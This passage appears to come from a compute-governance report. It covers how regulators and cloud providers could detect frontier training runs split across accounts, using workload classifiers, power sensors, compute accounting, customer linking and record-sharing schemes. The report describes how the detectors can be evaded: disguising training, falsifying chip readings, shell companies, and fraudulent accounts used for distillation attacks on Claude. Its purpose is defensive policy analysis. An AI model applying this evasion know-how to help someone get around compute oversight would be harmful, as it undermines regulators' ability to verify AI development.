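| Unseen disguises by an evader who had studied the classifier | 43% and 87% detected, for two types |

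The last row describes an extreme case, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the regulator's detector. After they trained the classifier on examples of those disguises, it detected all of them.

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a chip that never trains anything would produce almost 90 false alarms a day, because a day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds. A provider would therefore have to look at the share of periods in which the classifier reports training. Even a 43% share is far above 3%, so a disguised run lasting weeks might still stand out. That holds only if the errors are spread evenly, and a disguise that works in one period could well work in all of them.

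### What the classifier adds

Rahman and Tajdari also showed why fixed thresholds aren't enough. They ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and measured how many operations the chip did per byte it moved from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the figure was in the same range as for training. Seferis and Fist's sort uses different measures, but it also relies on fixed thresholds. A provider could use the sort to find large jobs and the classifier to discard those that aren't training.

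This would shorten the list of several hundred customers, but many of those left would be ordinary companies training their own models. The classifier can't determine whether two clusters are training the same model, and it doesn't measure the size of the whole run.

The classifier would probably also label most of the work in reinforcement learning as inference, so a provider would undercount the training run's compute.

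The tests were also small compared with real training. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, trained no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and tested only Nvidia hardware. They left out some common kinds of work, including serving many users at once.

The results depend on accurate readings. A company that operates its own chips controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would need tamper-resistant reporting. Falsification is less of a concern when a developer rents from a provider that controls the machines, which is the usual case in a divided run. The readings would be harder to trust if a customer rented whole machines and installed its own system software.

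### Measuring from outside the chip

Two studies use a sensor around the chip's power cable instead of the chip's own readings. The operator's software can't falsify what the sensor records. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 in 930 five-second samples, covering training and inference with 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training appeared when the chip updated the model's parameters.

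Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three disguises it wasn't trained on, and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the parameter update raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same losses applied to a $205 million run, its cost would rise to between $285 million and $670 million. Splitting the run between two providers adds about $30 million by the earlier estimate, so a developer that had to both divide the run and disguise each piece would spend most of the extra money on the disguise.

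Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that would suit the first step of Seferis and Fist's sort, where the provider asks what a job is for. He recorded a chip's supply current while it did the work its operator had declared, then looked for anything that didn't match. The detector needed no examples of training. It caught at least 99.9% of the training periods, including disguised ones, and in a continuous test it found all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds.

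Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a cluster of 1,100 chips would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a good initial recording. A recording that leaves out legitimate work causes constant alarms, which at least show that something is wrong, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training without any outward sign.

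Both studies used a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Inspectors would also need physical access to install the sensors, so the sensors are better suited to a treaty between governments than to routine checks on cloud customers.

### Counting without classifying

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to identify large training runs from individual chips, because all AI work consists of the same basic arithmetic. They describe an accounting method that avoids this problem, in which a data centre's operator shows what its chips did and proves that too few operations are left over for a forbidden run.

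*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a simpler version for cloud companies. Twice a year, each provider would use billing and allocation records to calculate and report how many operations each large customer had used. Where a provider couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a standard assumption. The total would include inference, so nobody would have to decide what a job was for, but a company with many users could exceed a limit without training anything.

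Avellar and Grunewald classify this mechanism as new and rate its effectiveness as medium. They say it would probably need an information-sharing platform, because customers could split their work across several providers. Twice-yearly reports would arrive too late to stop a 90-day run, though they could support a penalty afterwards.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests checking chips instead of customers. Each chip's built-in software would regularly save a snapshot of its work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Spreading a run over more chips doesn't help the developer hide it, because the total chip time stays the same and more chips hold evidence.

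If inspectors sampled 100 chips out of a million and a run had used 10,000 of them, the chance of picking at least one of the run's chips would be 63%. If the run had used 20,000 chips for half as long, the chance would rise to 87%, provided each chip had saved at least one snapshot. The names on the accounts make no difference to these odds. However, inspectors would need a register of the chips and access to them, and manufacturers would have to build in the snapshot software.

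## Whether providers can link related customers

The method Seferis and Fist propose adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it works only if the provider already knows which accounts belong together. Establishing that accounts under different names serve the same person or project is called customer linking. Cloud companies have good records for linking their own customers, especially the few that rent thousands of chips. Linking customers across companies is much harder because no AI rule in force requires providers to compare records.

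### Records that a provider can match

Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of six compute providers, from Amazon's cloud to small GPU-rental firms, to list the customer data these companies collect. The list includes names, phone numbers, identity documents, tax numbers, card and bank details, IP addresses, devices, time zones and languages. Providers gather this data to send bills, sell more services and catch fraud, but they could also use it to link accounts.

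| Type of record | What could link two accounts | Why unrelated customers might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same tax number, director or owner | One agent acts as a director for many small companies |
| Payment | The same bank account or card | One investor or reseller pays for several start-ups |
| Contract | The same signatory or address, or one contract starting as another ends | Companies use the same law firm, or order when a new chip arrives |
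| Access | The same IP address or device | Companies share an office or a contractor |
| Usage | The same cluster design, or data moving between the accounts | Cluster sizes are standard, and business partners exchange data |

A matching tax number is strong evidence that two customers are related, and a provider can search for such matches automatically. Most other matches are weaker evidence, so a provider would need several before linking two customers.

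Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the identity and access data. Billing records are harder to fake, so they are more useful against a customer who lies. Suppose one account releases 32,000 chips and a supposedly unrelated account takes 32,000 later the same day. If several terabytes, about the size of a partly trained large model, moved from the first account's storage to the second's in between, the provider would have good reason to ask questions.

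Egan and Heim (2023) propose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that each provider be responsible for detecting when a single entity acts as several customers. They think providers probably already do some of this to stop people from getting around their terms of service.

A provider can link affiliates that use their real names by asking who owns them. Egan and Heim suggest collecting each large customer's tax number, the names of its directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners, and the details of anyone to whom it sublets the chips. Subsidiaries of the same company that answered truthfully would name the same owner.

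### How many matches would be false

Linking customers gets harder as a provider grows, because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of customers. With n customers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a provider with 50,000 customers has about 1.25 billion. If its matching wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 1,250 false links.

Suppose ten of those customers are developers that have each divided a run among three accounts. Three accounts form three pairs, so there are 30 true links to find. Even if the provider finds all 30, only about one in 43 of the links it flags would be real. These numbers are illustrative, and a real error rate would depend on the records the provider matched.

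Requiring two matches instead of one reduces false links between customers less than it seems to. If one in a thousand pairs of unrelated customers shares an IP address, and one in a thousand shares a source of payment, one in a million would share both only if the two coincidences were independent. They often aren't. For example, start-ups in the same incubator might share both an office network and an investor who pays their cloud bills.

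Comparing fewer customers helps much more. The table shows the expected number of false links if the provider looks only at its larger customers.

| Customers compared | Pairs | False links at one in a million | False links at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 million | 12 | 1,250 |
| 500 | 125,000 | 0.1 | 12 |

If a provider had 500 customers with more than a thousand chips each, even a crude matching method would produce about a dozen false links, which staff could check by telephone. Comparing only customers of that size would miss a run split into very small pieces, such as the hundred-way parallel split with 320 chips per piece. To include those pieces, the provider would have to compare more customers and accept more false links.

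The consequences for a wrongly linked customer matter as much as the error rate. A phone call is a small nuisance, but closing the account would repeat the mistake of the IRS investigators who seized bank accounts because of a pattern of deposits and interviewed the owners afterwards.

### Fraudulent accounts that copied AI models

Some of the best-documented cases of linking come from Anthropic, which sells access to AI models rather than to chips. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models as training material. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might well have sent.

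Anthropic could tell that the accounts were working in groups. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic then worked out who was behind each group, mainly from IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a message. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

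Anthropic published no start or end dates for the three campaigns, though it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of different types and used different routes to the service.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to customers in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

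The copying continued after this report. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese business news story, reports a complaint that Anthropic made to two US senators in June. Anthropic alleged that people connected with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts over 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June 2026. That is an average of about 26 conversations per account per day.

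Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists copying through distillation among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven developers, up from three in February, according to The Hacker News's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). By October, early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the data the copiers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

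These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and its counts leave out any accounts it failed to notice. The accusations are still good evidence that a provider can link thousands of accounts opened under false names. But a compute provider would lack one of Anthropic's main clues, the tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from hundreds of accounts, because cloud companies don't normally look at their customers' code or data.

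### Mining cryptocurrency on free accounts

*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a January 2023 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group based in South Africa that mined cryptocurrency on cloud companies' free and trial accounts. The group created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on the hosting service Heroku.

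Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, more than three years before researchers first uncovered the operation in October 2022. The next month, the group was creating accounts on GitHub, a service for storing and running code, at its fastest rate, three to five a minute.

Most of the evidence came from the group's own files. Unit 42 collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's software and access logs, and used them to count the accounts. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's that providers can link accounts from their own records. Unit 42 also found unpaid bills on several accounts, which suggested that the group had used fake or stolen cards. One of the largest of these bills was $190. The case does show how long an operation can last when each account is too small to be worth investigating.

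All those accounts supplied very little computing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*, a free GitHub account came with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The group would have needed several thousand such accounts to earn $137.

### A dozen large contracts

A developer could not realistically train a frontier model this way, even with paid accounts. Suppose each account rented a single server with eight H100s for 90 days. An undivided run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 chips, or 4,000 such accounts, but a divided run would lose a lot of compute in reconciling thousands of copies of the model. Extending the earlier estimate of that loss gives about 30,000 accounts, each spending about $51,000, for a total of $1.5 billion. Eight chips also have too little memory for a model suited to a run of this size.

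The realistic case is a few large customers, such as the three affiliates with twelve contracts for about 3,200 H100s each. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, noted that renting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation with the provider. Chips were scarce then, so that threshold may have risen since. But a $20 million contract would still involve salespeople, engineers, lawyers and probably a credit check.

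The provider would therefore know far more about each customer than Anthropic knew about a fake account. It would have the customer's company documents, know which bank sends the money, and have staff who have met the customer's engineers. For a customer this large, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks perform on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

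However, twelve contracts don't produce the kind of pattern that exposed the fake accounts. Automated checks are good at detecting 500 accounts that log in at the same second, but there is little evidence of a link when three companies each sign a contract in the same month. The companies may also be genuine, with real offices and bank accounts, so a fraud check would find nothing wrong.

A threshold rule also requires more complete linking than fraud prevention does. Anthropic benefits each time it closes a fraudulent account, even if it misses others. In the twelve-contract example, a regulator would have to connect ten contracts to show a total of 10^26 FLOP. But connecting two might be enough to open an investigation, and the developer would then have to explain itself.

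### Sharing records between providers

Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that US compute providers identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records on them and report those that match a high-risk profile. A provider would receive internal alerts when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached 100% without completing the identity checks.

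Those warnings would catch a run at the threshold if it were divided equally between two providers, since each half would be 50% of the threshold, but would miss one divided equally among three. In the twelve-contract example, each contract is 10% of the threshold, and a provider that linked all three affiliates would count 30%. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so warnings would seldom go to customers without cause. A developer that divides its run would be among the customers far below the threshold.

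They therefore wanted providers to share information about customers who buy from several of them. They acknowledged that competition law might prevent this and suggested private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

In one common version, the providers turn each customer's identifier x, such as a tax number, into a large number H(x). The first provider raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the second raises its own to a secret power b. They swap lists, and each applies its secret power to the other's list. For a shared customer both lists now contain the same value, because

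(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a.

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backwards, so neither provider can read the other entries.

The technique finds only exact matches. If the providers compared the affiliates' tax numbers, they would find that each affiliate had four contracts totaling 4 × 10^25 FLOP. They would find the true total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP only if every provider recorded and compared the parent company's identifier. Contracts signed under a false name at any provider would be missing from the total.

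Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. They argued that providers should report in a standard format, so that someone could add the figures together, and that the US government should extend the checks to American customers. To limit the loss of privacy, providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That limit conflicts with adding the figures together when a run is divided, because a provider with an ordinary order for 3,200 chips has no grounds for suspicion until it learns about the other contracts.

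### Monitoring use below the threshold

Heim and Egan also advised the Commerce Department to watch compute use below the reporting threshold. They had two separate measures in mind.

The first was for US cloud companies to tell the department every six months how much AI compute customers in each region had contracted. A sharp rise in small purchases by companies based in China, for example, might mean that developers were splitting their runs, or equally that they were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training. The department could then decide whether to tighten export controls.

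Providers could easily compile regional totals, but these are too coarse to reveal one run. The twelve contracts are worth about $245 million together, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in the GPU-rental market, though it might stand out in a country that had previously rented very little. Regional totals would also count a Shanghai company's Dublin subsidiary as an Irish customer. The November export rule avoids this problem by using the ultimate parent instead.

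The second measure was for providers to share information about individual customers who were approaching the threshold. With private set intersection, a provider would learn only that such a customer was also using a significant amount of compute elsewhere. This could reveal a divided run, but only if the government set a low enough level for sharing to begin. A level of 80% of 10^26 would cover none of the divided runs in this section, while Seferis and Fist's level of 10^24 would cover all twelve contracts.

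A lower starting point brings in more providers and more customers who have done nothing unusual. Egan and Heim justified their original scheme partly by arguing that it would affect very few customers or providers.

### How banks share suspicions

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act already lets US financial institutions share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. To take part, a bank must register with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, and renew its registration each year. It must also check that the other bank has registered, protect the information, and use it only for purposes such as reporting a crime or deciding whether to keep the customer.

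In return, the law gives the bank a safe harbour. The customer can't successfully sue it for sharing the information under these conditions, or for not telling them it did, even if their contract promised confidentiality.

Taking part in FinCEN's information-sharing program is voluntary. Thousands of institutions have registered, and FinCEN continues to encourage others to join, but registration doesn't show how often a bank shares anything. A bank that answers a competitor's question uses its own staff time to help that competitor. Compute providers would probably be even less willing to share, because the customers in question would be among their largest.

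A compute law could usefully copy the safe harbour in section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which would remove providers' fear of lawsuits over sharing customer information. Copying the rest of the section would do little about divided runs, because sharing under it begins with a suspicion. The banks that each sold Waldemar Ratzlaf one modest cashier's check had no suspicions to share, and neither would two cloud providers that had each rented 16,000 chips to the same developer. To detect divided runs, providers would have to routinely exchange records on all large customers.

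The neighbouring section, 314(a), may suit compute better. It lets FinCEN send banks the names of suspects on behalf of investigators, and the banks must search their records and report any matches. If a compute regulator with this power found just one of the twelve contracts and identified the parent, it could ask every provider about that parent. Any provider that had correctly recorded the parent as the customer's owner would find its own contracts in minutes.

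### Obstacles to sharing

Cloud customers expect secrecy, and the size of a training run reveals a lot about a developer's plans. Some of the largest providers also build their own models. Google, for example, rents chips to companies that compete with its Gemini models, and it would gain from knowing how much those companies rent from Microsoft. Even with private set intersection, Google would learn which of its customers had a second supplier. Heim and Egan proposed that providers send the information to the government, which could add up the totals without telling any provider about the others.

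The same arrangement would ease the antitrust problem, since competitors would not share information directly with each other. Egan and Heim also pointed to a precedent for direct exchange. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have stated that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for compute. Competing AI companies already exchange some information about fraud. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together against copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a list of hostile accounts is less commercially sensitive than a list of what each customer buys, so the precedent applies only partly to compute.

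Data protection law is less of an obstacle for companies' records than for individuals', because a compute total belongs to a company. But directors' and owners' names and employees' log-in records are personal data. European law requires a legal basis for using them for a new purpose, and the EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a European customer to the customer's own government, which would then pass on an agreed part of the information.

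Resellers make linking unreliable. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller sees one customer and could wrongly treat the chips as a single project, when they may serve fifty unrelated companies. It could also fail to link the purchases of a developer that buys through three resellers. To avoid these errors, the provider would need the names of the final customers, and Anthropic's experience suggests that some resellers would try hard to hide them.

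Ownership records have weaknesses too. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to disclose their owners to FinCEN, which took effect in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI makes it easier to forge identity documents and possibly business records.

Small providers may not have a compliance department. The burden could still be modest if the law required them to report only each large customer's parent company, chip type and chip-hours, most of which already appear in the contract or on the invoice. Exempting them would be simpler, but ten exempt providers could together host a large part of a split training run.

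Foreign providers are the hardest to include. A developer can place some of its contracts in a country that requires no reports, and a government that wants data centres may welcome the business. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They also raise the possibility of supplying advanced chips only to countries that join. That would put pressure on governments to join, though it might encourage some to buy chips elsewhere.

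Linking a subsidiary to its parent also has no effect unless a rule attaches a consequence to the link. According to 台灣產經新聞網, OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they served Singapore subsidiaries of companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The connections were not hidden, and US law allowed the sales.

### What exists in December 2026

Most of the tools for linking customers within one company exist, while most of the proposals for linking them across companies remain on paper.

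| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Providers match their own accounts to catch fraud | In use, voluntarily |
| AI companies share signs of fraudulent accounts with cloud providers and authorities | In use, voluntarily |
| Data centres abroad investigate who owns customers of advanced chips | Required by the November 2026 export rule |
| US cloud providers verify all foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, not adopted |
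| Providers share large customers' compute totals with each other or a regulator | Proposed |
| Providers report use below the threshold | Proposed |
| Safe harbour for providers that share records | Exists for banks, not for compute |

An export rule comes closest to giving a government a list of cloud customers sorted by owner. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, a company applying to ship H200-class chips to China or Macau can qualify for a more lenient review. To do so it must, among other things, describe how the recipient checks its customers and list the intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

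An official with several of these lists could notice the same parent company on more than one. But the lists don't have to show how much compute each user will get, and they cover only chips bound for China and Macau. To add up the compute in the twelve contracts, the official would need a list from every large provider that included each user's chip-hours.
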